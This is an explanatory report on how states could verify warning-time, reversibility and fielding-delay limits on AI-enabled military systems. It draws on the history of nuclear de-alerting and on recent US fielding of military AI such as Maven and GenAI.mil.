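# Verifying warning-time and reversibility limits on AI-enabled military systems

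## Warning time, reversibility and verification: the basic ideas

A warning-time limit is an agreement between states to keep certain weapons in a condition from which it takes a known minimum time to make them ready for use. If one state starts to ready its weapons, the others have that time, less however long they took to notice, in which to react. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where its usual name is de-alerting: lengthening the time a state needs to launch weapons that it intends to keep. (Deactivation is something else, the disabling of weapons already due for elimination.)

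States could agree to warning-time or reversibility limits on some of their AI-enabled military systems, and also to slow the introduction of new ones. As of December 2026, no agreement of either kind exists for AI, so any account of how one would work has to rely on proposals and on inference from treaties about missiles and radars.

### What counts as an AI-enabled military system

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle or command system that depends on trained AI software for a military function such as finding or attacking targets. The software may run on the weapon itself. Ordinary drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and most of them crash or drift off course when jamming cuts it. A fully autonomous drone, given only a goal, would plan its own route, navigate without GPS, identify the target and choose how to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis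 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that nobody has yet fielded a machine that does all of this and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest.

The software may also be far from any weapon. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI command system, began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes it as a program that now combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troop positions, picks out possible targets, assesses the available aircraft and missiles, and offers a commander options. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek analysis published in November 2026, reports that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Within a month the total had reached 13,000.

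"AI-enabled" is a wider term than "autonomous". Under the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update, a system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A command system that leaves the final choice to an officer is not autonomous by this definition, but it is still AI-enabled, and it may matter more to the outcome of a war than any single type of drone.

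### Three speeds

The figure of 1,000 targets in a day measures combat speed, meaning how fast a system finds, chooses and attacks targets once it is in use. Militaries are buying these systems in large part for their combat speed. Palantir is reportedly Maven's main contractor, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that an adversary becomes obsolete once a system can cut the kill chain (the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it) from hours to seconds.

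A warning-time limit restricts how quickly a state can restore a system it has disabled, not how fast the system operates in combat. A covered system is disabled when it cannot perform the limited function until someone has done specified work on it. Reactivation time runs from the decision to restore disabled systems until a militarily significant number of them are ready.

Fielding means bringing a new system, or a new AI model, into use by military units for the first time. In April 2026 the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude, and Newsmax reported that the Pentagon was considering models from Google, xAI and OpenAI to replace it. Such a swap would count as fielding even though the satellites, screens and aircraft would stay the same.

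These speeds vary independently. For example, a hypothetical drone that picks its target in one second might be stored with a part missing and need a month to be made ready, while a slow planning program locked with a password might be running again minutes after an officer types it in. The password lock is a far more reversible restraint than the missing part. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and it covers how quickly, cheaply and secretly a state can undo a restraint. A state can undo a password lock quickly and cheaply, and satellites cannot detect someone typing the password.

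### Why states might want such limits

States have often tried to restrain weapons that make a crisis more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists intermediate-range missiles, missile defences and weapons of mass destruction in space among the examples. A force that is always ready can attack without warning, so in a crisis neighbouring states may be tempted to mobilise or strike on a guess. If the force is kept disabled, it has to be made ready before it can attack, and others may notice that work. Scharre and Lamberth also find that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in a state's decision whether to accept limits on it. A state gives up less under a warning-time limit than under a ban, because it keeps the weapon.

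Not every state would necessarily want such an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China notify each other of very large AI training runs. He thinks such a deal is plausible if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the cost of emergency counter-measures exceeds what concealment would gain. A state that believes its lead will be durable and decisive has no reason to join. Daley is writing about model training rather than drone readiness, but a warning-time agreement would involve a similar bargain and have the same weakness.

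A long reactivation time can also give a government more time to correct errors before the first strike, when it may learn that the alarm it was responding to was false. But it would not slow decisions once a system is in use. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials confirmed American involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI; when O'Connor wrote, the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the software proposes. A long reactivation time would not have given those operators more time, because Maven was already running and the problem Feldstein describes is the speed of combat.

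A limit on fielding is more relevant to cases like Minab, because it allows time for testing. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them. A waiting period would allow time to build and test those features, but would not require anyone to do so.

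At present, however, the pressure is to move quickly. Mittelsteadt (2021) warned in *AI Verification* that buggy or poorly tested AI in control of lethal weapons could do great harm. CSIS replies, in effect, that waiting is also dangerous, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States cannot match that rate of learning by deliberating. CSIS wants the experiments to take place in training and exercises, not with untested machines in battle, but its argument still favours haste. That argument would be weaker if the rival also had to wait and there were some way to check that it was doing so.

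### The timing condition

Arms controllers divide that checking into monitoring, which is the gathering of information, and verification, which is a political judgement about whether a state is complying. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, poses three questions about the task: whether it is possible to detect a forbidden activity, who decides that it is forbidden, and what the response should be. Each of these steps takes time. A warning-time limit does its job only if together they take less time than the reactivation:

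**reactivation time > detection delay + assessment time + response time**

The left-hand side depends on the militarily significant number, which is the smallest number of ready systems that would give one side an advantage worth worrying about. By CSIS's count, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. In a war on that scale, fifty hidden drones would hardly matter. For a command system, the number may be as low as one, because a single working copy could direct a whole force.

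Detection delay is the time from the start of a reactivation until the other side knows of it. The other side might learn of it from a satellite, an inspector or a sensor. For software, it might learn from a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes and does not reveal its contents) or from attestation (a signed report from a device's own hardware that identifies the software it is running). Warning time is the reactivation time minus the detection delay, which is the time the other side has between learning of a reactivation and facing systems that are ready. A cautious planner will assume that work starts as soon as the decision is made, because a gap between the two lengthens the reactivation time on paper without giving the other side any warning.

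Assessment time is the time a government needs to decide what the evidence means. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, divides this work between analysts, who sort and compare data, and leaders, who decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it is dangerous. The leaders' decision is almost always a matter of judgement and can take a long time.

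Response time runs from that decision until counter-measures are in place. If the counter-measure is to restore one's own disabled systems, both sides must take about the same time to return to readiness, a requirement known as timing equivalence. A state that needs forty days cannot be ready as soon as a rival that needs thirty, even if it learns of the rival's move immediately. Restoring systems can also start a re-alerting race, a crisis in which each side hurries to restore its disabled weapons first.

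Suppose, for example, that a state needs 30 days to restore a militarily significant number of drones and that sensors detect the work within 1 day. The other government takes 3 days to assess the evidence and needs 14 days to prepare its defences. The right-hand side is then 18 days, so the condition holds with 12 days to spare. The warning time is 29 days.

Now suppose that the owner can restore the drones in 6 hours and that the only check is a monthly inspection. A state that starts work just after the inspectors leave will have its force ready more than 29 days before they return. Daley writes that a monitoring scheme that catches a forbidden training run only after the model exists and its owners have copied it "provides information, not a warning", and the same is true of the monthly inspection. Better monitoring would not solve the problem. Even if a sensor detected the work as soon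 as it began, the other side would have only 6 hours to assess and respond, and it needs 17 days.

The 30-day delay in the first example would also fail if monthly inspections replaced the sensors, because the right-hand side would rise to 47 days. With the same times for assessment and response, inspections would have to be less than 13 days apart. A long delay can therefore make up for slow detection, and quick detection for a short delay, only up to a point, so an agreement that specifies just one of them gives little assurance of enough warning.

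### Nitze's standard

The timing condition restates an old idea as arithmetic. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under President Reagan, held that verification is effective if one can detect a militarily significant breach of a treaty's limits in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Mittelsteadt takes this as the goal for checking military AI. In the timing condition, military significance fixes the number of systems that matter, and the times needed to detect and respond are the terms on the right. The violator loses the benefit only if those terms add up to less than the time it needs to get ready. Nitze did not write an inequality, so this version is an inference from his words. A warning-time limit differs from a missile ban in that negotiators agree on the time a violator would need to assemble a useful force, instead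 of having to take it as given.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. When Nitze defended the treaty before the Senate in 1988, he did not ask for certainty that verification would catch every violation. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that he admitted the Soviets might hide some missiles somewhere in their vast territory, but claimed they could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces the same standard back to the arms talks of the 1970s.

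Critics have attacked it from two directions. Officials in the Reagan administration thought it too lax because it seemed to excuse violations that carried no military risk, which they also wanted to be able to detect. The usual example is the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in the early 1980s. It broke the treaty on missile defences, but Podvig and Woolf judge that it could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory. There was therefore no military benefit to deny, and the timing condition does not address such cases. Washington pursued the matter anyway, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

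The other, more fundamental complaint was that the United States would not respond even to a violation it had detected, because it lacked either the means or the will. Many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s believed this, according to the Congressional Research Service. If they were right, the response time was infinite and no delay could have been long enough. Ifft regards most verification efforts of the past half-century as successes, but calls the response to violations probably their weakest part, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

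How far the standard applies to AI depends on why a hidden force would have been useless. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, given by the agency's deputy director in support of the INF Treaty, explained that the Soviets could not have tested the hidden missiles, trained troops to use them or maintained bases for them without being detected. That argument is weaker for software, because a state could test a forbidden targeting program indoors on recorded data, and its crews could practise on the same drones with a permitted program installed.

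## Proposals to lower the alert level of nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms controllers worried as much about missiles in known positions as about hidden ones. Crews could launch the missiles in known positions within minutes of an order. The United States and the Soviet Union kept these missiles ready partly because they feared losing them. An attacker can aim at a missile in a fixed silo, and a state that waits for the warheads to land may have few missiles left to fire back. Both sides therefore prepared for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors have detected an attack but before the warheads arrive.

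Keeping nuclear forces on high alert leaves very little time to discover a mistake. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and officials activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase for the first time in a real emergency. After about eight minutes, officers worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American probe sent up to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about it weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) treats the episode as proof that the alert forces were dangerous. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Karas (2001) points out that outsiders do not know how close Yeltsin came to the wrong conclusion. He thinks a nuclear reply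 to a single missile is unlikely in peacetime, but is less confident about what would happen in a crisis.

### The stand-down of 1991

The largest cut in alert levels came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a few weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered US strategic bombers to stand down. For decades, crews had kept many of them ready to take off with a few minutes' warning. Air force personnel now unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and stored them. Bush also ended the alert of 450 Minuteman II missiles and of the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines, all due for elimination under START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. According to Blair and colleagues, this took only a few days.

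Mikhail Gorbachev answered about a week later. He ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness, and confined rail-based missiles to their garrisons. Over the following months, both countries moved thousands of short-range warheads from their armies and navies into central depots.

Bush deliberately avoided negotiations. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes his view that talks "would only perpetuate these systems". In 1991 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered nuclear weapons taken off ships. The study notes that he had objected to this two years earlier because putting them back in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal.

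Only the bombers' stand-down was de-alerting, because the bombers stayed in service. The Minuteman II and Poseidon missiles were already being retired, so standing them down was deactivation. Standing down the bombers did little to reduce US security. Karas observes that it made them easier to destroy on the ground, but nobody seriously doubted that the United States could still retaliate with its other forces.

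Some later steps went further. NATO had kept its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe at minutes' notice, and it lengthened the notice to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. Britain announced in 1998 that its one missile submarine on patrol would need several days' notice to fire. The US Air Force gave its B-1B bombers a purely conventional role in 1997, with a plan that would allow their return to nuclear duty within six months.

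In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. This was the best-known step of the period, but it did much less. Blair and colleagues give it little military weight because commanders can reload target coordinates within seconds and a Russian missile launched without a target would switch back to its wartime one. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's strategic nuclear forces, had no objection. Kristensen and McKinzie quote its description of de-targeting as "an easy-to-reverse action" with political potential and no effect on the ability to fight.

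### The 1997 proposal

Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel proposed extending the 1991 method to most of the missiles still on alert. The American president would again act first. The United States would store the warheads of its 50 MX missiles, which carried ten each, and pin open the safety switches on about 500 Minuteman III missiles so that their engines could not ignite. It would also store the warheads of eight Trident submarines due for retirement, cut the number of warheads on each missile on the remaining submarines from eight to four, and replace the high-yield warheads that most threatened Russian silos. Submarines at sea would need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch.

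Russia would then remove the warheads from 46 SS-24 missiles and from 15 submarines, and immobilise the other silo missiles it was due to retire. It would hold all its submarines at 24 hours' notice and disable its truck-mounted launchers so that crews would need at least a few hours to restore them.

Each country would keep a reserve that the other could not find. The American reserve would be up to 576 warheads on six submarines. Russia's would be 128 to 400 warheads on two submarines and another 9 to 18 on trucks hidden in the field. The three authors thought most of the work would take a year or two.

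Blair and colleagues also thought that most of the means of checking already existed. Satellites could count submarines in port, and each side could use some of its annual START I inspections to confirm the other's steps. Later, electronic seals could show, over an encrypted satellite link, whether anyone had put a removed part back. They conceded that neither country could determine the condition of submarines at sea without rather elaborate arrangements, but still proposed the 24-hour rule.

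The plan depended on Russia following the American lead, and Karas doubted that it would. He wrote that Russia might welcome the American steps because they offset its growing weakness, but then refuse to take similar steps because those would widen the gap again.

### The physical measures

Removing warheads creates the longest delay. Karas estimates that it would add hours to days to the time needed to launch a single land-based missile, and weeks to months to the time needed to launch tens to hundreds. Larger forces take longer because crews have to reinstall the warheads one missile at a time, and he expects this step, rather than transport, to be the bottleneck. He quotes Blair, who thought that the US Air Force would need years to reload its whole Minuteman force because it had too few vehicles, warhead bays and trained crews.

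Inspectors could check that the warheads had been removed by examining a random sample of missiles. The number of inspections needed depends on how many secretly reloaded missiles a state wants to be able to detect, how soon, and with what confidence. A state would need many inspections if it feared that the other side could reload one or more missiles a day and gain an advantage within weeks. Sensors on the silo doors could replace many of these inspections by giving prompt notice of activity at many silos at once. Karas saw little benefit in also guarding the stored warheads, because nobody could rule out spare warheads elsewhere, so the missiles would need monitoring in any case.

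Russian officials and analysts complained about the cost. The analyst Vladimir Belous wrote that each missile would need an electronic simulator in place of its warhead so that operators could monitor the missile's condition, and that each missile division would need a several-million-dollar store for 180 to 200 warheads. Karas was not entirely persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to bear similar costs for missiles it was going to scrap. The stores would also be vulnerable, because an enemy who knew where one was could probably destroy it with a small nuclear attack or a large conventional one. Moving the warheads around on vehicles would reduce this risk but make them easier to steal.

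Disabling a missile's power supply or guidance system is cheaper, but it delays a launch by hours, or days at most. The simplest method is to pin a switch open, so that a maintenance crew has to enter each silo, pull out the pin and close the switch by hand before the missile can be launched. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety* (Nunn and Blair, 1997) proposed taking the guidance units out of the MX missiles and storing them inside the silos.

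An inspector can confirm that a part is missing or disconnected, but it is much harder to confirm that the missile cannot fly without it. Karas thought that neither side could be very sure the missile had no backup for the part unless its owner provided detailed design information. Door sensors would reveal repair crews entering silos, but mobile missiles are kept in garages, which crews could enter through a wall, the floor or the ceiling. The inspections would also have to be more intrusive than those under START I. The advantages are that the warheads stay on their missiles instead of accumulating in a depot, and that both sides can restore their missiles quickly, so neither has long to exploit a head start.

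Blocking the silo doors is the crudest of the measures. One suggestion was to remove the high-pressure gas generators that opened the lids of Russian silos, so that a crew would need a large crane. Another was to pile rocks on the lid, which a bulldozer would have to clear. The delay would be some hours per silo. Karas thought satellite pictures were not enough to verify the rocks, since the owner could use imitation rocks or a heap so small that the door would push it aside. Inspectors would have to examine the doors on the ground.

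The measure would also disrupt routine work, because crews would have to clear the door for every repair and every START I inspection of the warheads underneath. Karas expected this to cost Russia more, because its large liquid-fuelled missiles had outlived their warranties and would need increasing maintenance.

About half of the American missile submarines at sea in 1997 were already on modified alert, in which the crew needs about 18 hours for tasks such as removing the flood plates from the launch tubes. The navy could have kept them in that condition at almost no cost, but Russia could not have verified an American declaration that it was doing so. Karas thought Russia was unlikely to disable any land-based missile in return for such a declaration.

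A more visible alternative was to keep the submarines at least a day's sailing out of range of their targets. One government could ask for a particular submarine to surface within a few hours, fly observers to the spot, and delay their report long enough for the submarine to disappear again. This would be expensive. Karas also considered a radio buoy that the submarine would release to give its position, but could not see how to prove that the crew had not passed the buoy to another boat. Russia could not have matched the out-of-range patrols, because it kept only one or two submarines at sea, and these stayed close to home and carried long-range missiles.

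### Karas's criteria

Karas judged all of these measures by five criteria. The first was visibility, meaning that the other side should readily be able to see that the forces are off alert. The second was that the measure and its monitoring should be simple and cheap enough for both countries, Russia in particular, to afford. The third was survivability balance, the effect on each side's ability to keep enough of its forces intact through an attack. The fourth was timing equivalence, and Karas added that a plan for de-alerting should include a well-considered plan for re-alerting. The fifth was that a measure should support the negotiated START reductions and not delay or complicate them. For measures that separate warheads from missiles, he also asked whether theft would become easier.

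No measure convincingly passed, mainly because the two countries had built different forces. Russia kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had a large share of its own on submarines that Russia could not find. If both had emptied their silos, American submarines could still have attacked the Russian missiles, and Russia would have lost the option of launching them first. The two countries would also have restored their forces at different speeds. A Russian SS-18 carried ten warheads and a Minuteman III at most three, so reloading the same number of missiles would have given Russia more warheads, although the United States could have put its bombers back on alert within days.

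Karas admits that his verdict depends on how strictly one applies the criteria. People who believe that a few hundred safe warheads deter any attacker need not worry much about a rival who secretly restores some missiles, or who restores them first, but those who think deterrence needs more will see both as dangerous. Blair held the first view but still insisted on adequate verification.

Karas viewed the same measures more favorably as a way to deactivate missiles. In March 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed that missiles due for elimination under the next treaty, START II, would first be deactivated by the end of 2003, and the United States wanted this done by removing their warheads. The physical work is the same, but the owner has already decided that it can do without the missiles, so it matters much less whether they would survive an attack or how quickly crews could restore them.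 The Russian complaint about simulators also matters less. A missile without a simulator would gradually become unreliable, but that adds reassurance if the owner plans to scrap it.

Officials did not always distinguish de-alerting from deactivation. At a Pentagon briefing on the 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, Assistant Secretary of Defense J. D. Crouch said that de-alerting usually refers to weapons "that you have decided to retire". By that definition, the bombers taken off alert in 1991 would not count as de-alerted. Deactivation also raised suspicion. Karas noted that Russia might want to preserve the deactivated missiles for a while as a hedge, because it could not build their replacements fast enough. START II collapsed after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

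### The Pentagon's objection

In April 1999 the Pentagon formally rejected de-alerting. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many of the options his department had studied were "not verifiable". The department considered verifiable measures, such as removing warheads, highly destabilising because steps to restore the weapons in a crisis "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events".

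Karas's findings give some support to both parts of Warner's statement. The submarine delays were nearly impossible to observe, and warhead removal, which inspectors could check fairly well, created stores worth attacking. But Warner's statement went further than the public evidence supports. Kristensen and McKinzie point out that the government has never released the analysis behind such conclusions. In a 1998 study that the government did release, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called de-alerting extremely destabilising because it would make a first strike more valuable to an opponent. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, the laboratory seems to have assumed that the United States would de-alert alone.

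Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, agrees with part of the objection. He writes that deeper de-alerting by both sides makes it easier, but also more critical, to verify that the weapons are off alert. When warheads lie in a few depots, a state that secretly readies even a small number of weapons could destroy most of the other side's stockpile.

Deep de-alerting lowers the militarily significant number of hidden weapons in the timing condition. Suppose a state hides ten ready missiles. They make little difference if its rival has 900 warheads on alert, but they may decide the war if the rival has none on alert and keeps all its warheads in three depots. Inspections that would be good enough in the first case would be far too weak in the second.

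Blair proposed separating the warheads from the missiles without gathering them in one place. In the United States, 225 silos would hold Minuteman missiles without warheads, and 225 neighbouring silos would hold the warheads. Eleven submarines would divide their launch tubes in the same way. Some bomber weapons would be kept in local storage, and Russia would take similar steps. Each side would then have a reserve of about 500 warheads that would take days to weeks to make ready. Blair rated this option highly for both verification and stability.

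Blair was more cautious about moving everything to depots, which would stretch the delay to weeks or months. He first wanted an exact count of stored warheads, the participation of all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a strict procedure for re-alerting. He also wanted depots that could withstand a small nuclear attack, and perhaps limits on conventional forces, since a state could use these to stop its rival from recovering. These demanding conditions suggest that the Pentagon was right to treat verification as the hard part. Warner feared a race to restore weapons, but Blair replied that forces already on alert are also prone to one.

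### Government positions and alert levels since 2009

In June 2009, the EastWest Institute, a non-partisan policy organisation, brought Russian and American experts together in Switzerland. In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert*, published that year, it argued that the debate had become stuck on technical fixes. If de-alerting only means making a prompt launch physically impossible, the institute reasoned, everyone concentrates on verifying the hardware, and opponents can dismiss the whole idea as unverifiable. It preferred to treat de-alerting as part of a change of doctrine, from launch on warning to retaliation after an attack. This might well make the subject easier to discuss, but it does not make compliance easier to check, because a government can change its doctrine, and change it back, without physically altering its missiles.

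Russian opponents at the meeting remained unconvinced. They said strict controls already ruled out an accidental launch, so de-alerting would solve a problem that did not exist. They objected that removing warheads, which they saw as the main option, would deprive the forces of their deterrent role. They considered the other methods either ineffective and impossible to verify or technically unfounded.

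The institute also offered a scale of readiness on which weapons on high alert can be fired within minutes, those on medium alert within hours, and those on low alert at several days' notice. It reserved "de-alerted" for weapons that would take much longer to fire, for example weeks. Blair and colleagues counted a 24-hour delay on submarines as de-alerting, but it would not qualify on this scale.

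The institute counted roughly 1,000 American warheads on alert in 2009 and about 1,200 Russian ones. For 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie estimated 920 American, 890 Russian, 80 French and 48 British warheads on alert, though the British and French missiles probably needed longer to launch. They thought China, India, Pakistan and Israel normally kept none on alert. Wright (2017) put the United States and Russia at about 900 each in *We've Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*.

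None of these figures is a count for 2026, and even when new they were less certain than they appear. In 2009 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that at least 96 per cent of his missile systems were ready within several dozen seconds. Kristensen and McKinzie, relying on private conversations with retired Russian officers, estimated that only about 15 per cent of one type of truck-mounted missile was on alert. The uncertainty arose partly because Russian officials used several terms for readiness without defining any of them. Kristensen and McKinzie could at least use the data that the United States and Russia exchanged under the New START treaty, which has since expired.

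As a candidate, President Obama pledged to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, but his 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept the existing posture. The stated reason was that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished re-alerting its weapons. Kristensen and McKinzie dispute this reasoning, arguing that both countries could de-alert and still deter an attack, and that the reductions since 1991 had not produced the instability critics predicted.

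Other states continued to press for lower alert levels. The De-alerting Group (2014), made up of Chile, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria and Switzerland, told an NPT meeting that almost 2,000 warheads were still ready for use within minutes and called this a common danger. Before the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a working paper urging nuclear-armed states to review their doctrines and take concrete steps to reduce operational readiness further. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) made the more modest request that the five recognised nuclear powers issue a joint statement supporting measures against unauthorised or unintended use. A state could adopt many such measures without lengthening its launch time.

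The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, but the prospects for firm commitments were already poor. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers, despite their other disputes, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators also dropped references to a successor to New START and to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, and put more emphasis on crisis communications and voluntary steps against miscalculation. Neither account lists alert levels among the disputes that prevented agreement. A negotiated limit on launch readiness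 does not seem close, thirty-five years after Bush took the bombers off alert.

### From warheads to software

Nobody in this debate was writing about AI, so applying their arguments to it is inference. Karas's criteria carry over with little change. Two states that limit their AI-enabled military systems will probably have different systems. If one relies on drones and the other on a command system, an identical delay for drones will hurt the first and hardly affect the second, much as empty silos would have hurt Russia more than the United States. Disabled drones in a known warehouse would also be a target, as stored warheads would have been.

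The distinction between de-alerting and deactivation also applies to AI-enabled military systems. A government will find it easiest to disable systems it no longer needs, and military software may go out of date quickly. An agreement that covered only last year's targeting models might be simple to negotiate and carry out, but it would restrain very little.

The main difference is the work needed to undo the restraint. A warhead is a countable object that a crew has to lift back onto its missile. Suppose a state has removed the warheads from 300 missiles and its crews can reinstall five a day. Restoring the force then takes 60 days, however urgent the order. Now suppose the same state has deleted the targeting software from 300 drones, and loading it takes an hour. If the state can load all the drones at once, the whole force is ready in an hour. The numbers are invented, but the examples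 show why Karas's estimate of weeks to months for a large force cannot simply be applied to AI. The delay he describes grows with the size of the force because labour is scarce. A software delay may not grow at all, unless the drones also lack a physical part that someone has to fit.

A further problem is that a state can copy a model file as often as it likes at almost no cost. Karas preferred to monitor missiles rather than warhead stores because he could not rule out a hidden stock of spare warheads. His argument is stronger for AI, since spare warheads are expensive and a state has a limited number of them. Inspectors would therefore learn more from the drone, or from the computer that runs a command system, than from counting files.

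The 1994 de-targeting agreement is the nearest nuclear precedent for a purely digital restraint. Strategic Command could accept it because it lost no ability to fight and its officers could restore the old targets within minutes. A military could accept a password lock on its targeting software just as easily.

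## Deciding which delay to limit and how to measure it

If a treaty requires systems to be "slow to field" or "slow to reactivate," negotiators have to specify which event starts the delay, which event ends it, and how many systems must be ready by then.

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has already set itself a time limit of this kind, although it is a maximum delay and a treaty would set a minimum. Its AI strategy of January 2026 told its digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest commercial models would be deployed within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Anyone can check when a company released a model, but the end of the period is vaguer, because "deployed" could describe a model running at one headquarters or on every base. A treaty would need a sharper definition of deployment.

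### The steps of first fielding

To field a new AI-enabled system, a military first trains a model or buys one and adapts it to military data and tasks. Engineers then integrate the model with a drone or command system, testers try out the result, and officials approve it. Finally, the military distributes the software and trains the crews.

Some of these steps can overlap, so the total time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, not the sum of all the steps. Suppose a military has bought a model and needs 20 days to adapt it, 15 to integrate it, 60 to test it, 10 to approve it and 1 to distribute it. Crew training takes 45 days and can begin once integration is finished, so it ends on day 80. The system is ready after 106 days. Halving the testing time would save only 26 days, because crew training would then finish last.

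A step belongs to this chain only if the next step has to wait for it. Operational testing of the newest version of Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers and cruisers, is much slower than delivery but did not delay it. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, says the Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with this version, Baseline 10, in June 2023. Operational testing began in the following fiscal year, and the Navy expects to finish it in fiscal 2028. If a treaty relies on testing to slow fielding, it has to forbid fielding before the tests end.

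### How fast US forces field software

The most detailed figures come from US Navy ships and concern combat software in general, not only AI. The Navy used to change this software only when a ship was in for maintenance. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, two senior Navy officials write that the Navy now sends updates over the air to radar, sonar and weapons systems at sea, but they do not give times for individual updates.

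Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that ships fighting in the Red Sea had used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make tactical and software changes, or about once every eight days. The loop starts with combat data. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance quotes the head of Naval Surface Forces as saying that the Navy took about 40 days to retrieve and analyse a ship's data after its first Red Sea engagement, but about 48 hours by January 2025. Writing a fix, testing it and sending it to the ship would take additional time.

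Smaller changes are even quicker. Analysts on shore helped the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale adjust the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it entered danger, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). During the war on Iran, the admiral in charge of the Navy's combat systems said the service was sending software improvements to deployed ships faster than ever, as Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*.

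Much of the fleet's other software takes longer to update. An executive at the contractor Leidos said in April 2026 that people still had to carry disks aboard in port to load the vast majority of applications, and that a full update of a ship's network software could take up to a year. *Leidos, Defense Unicorns Land Navy OTA for Software Container Prototype Testing* (Jamison, 2026), which quotes him, reports on a contract to test a remote alternative, so the executive had some interest in making the old method sound slow.

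Commercial language models have arrived more slowly than the strategy calls for. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for them, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August 2026, nearly nine months later. Claude never joined them because the Pentagon refused contract terms that its maker, Anthropic, wanted against its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons.

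This shows that a contract or an approval can hold up a model that already exists, although it is not a strict test of the 30-day target, which runs from each model's release and not from an official's promise. Distribution was much less of an obstacle. The Department of War (2026) later reported that more than 1.6 million of its personnel used the portal in its first six months. But the portal handles unclassified work such as planning documents and travel forms, and a model that helps to choose targets would also need to be integrated with weapons and sensors.

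Official policy is to remove the slow steps. The January strategy lists testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" to fast fielding, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in statute. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, sets no specific deadline for this. It still requires testing and evaluation, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for them.

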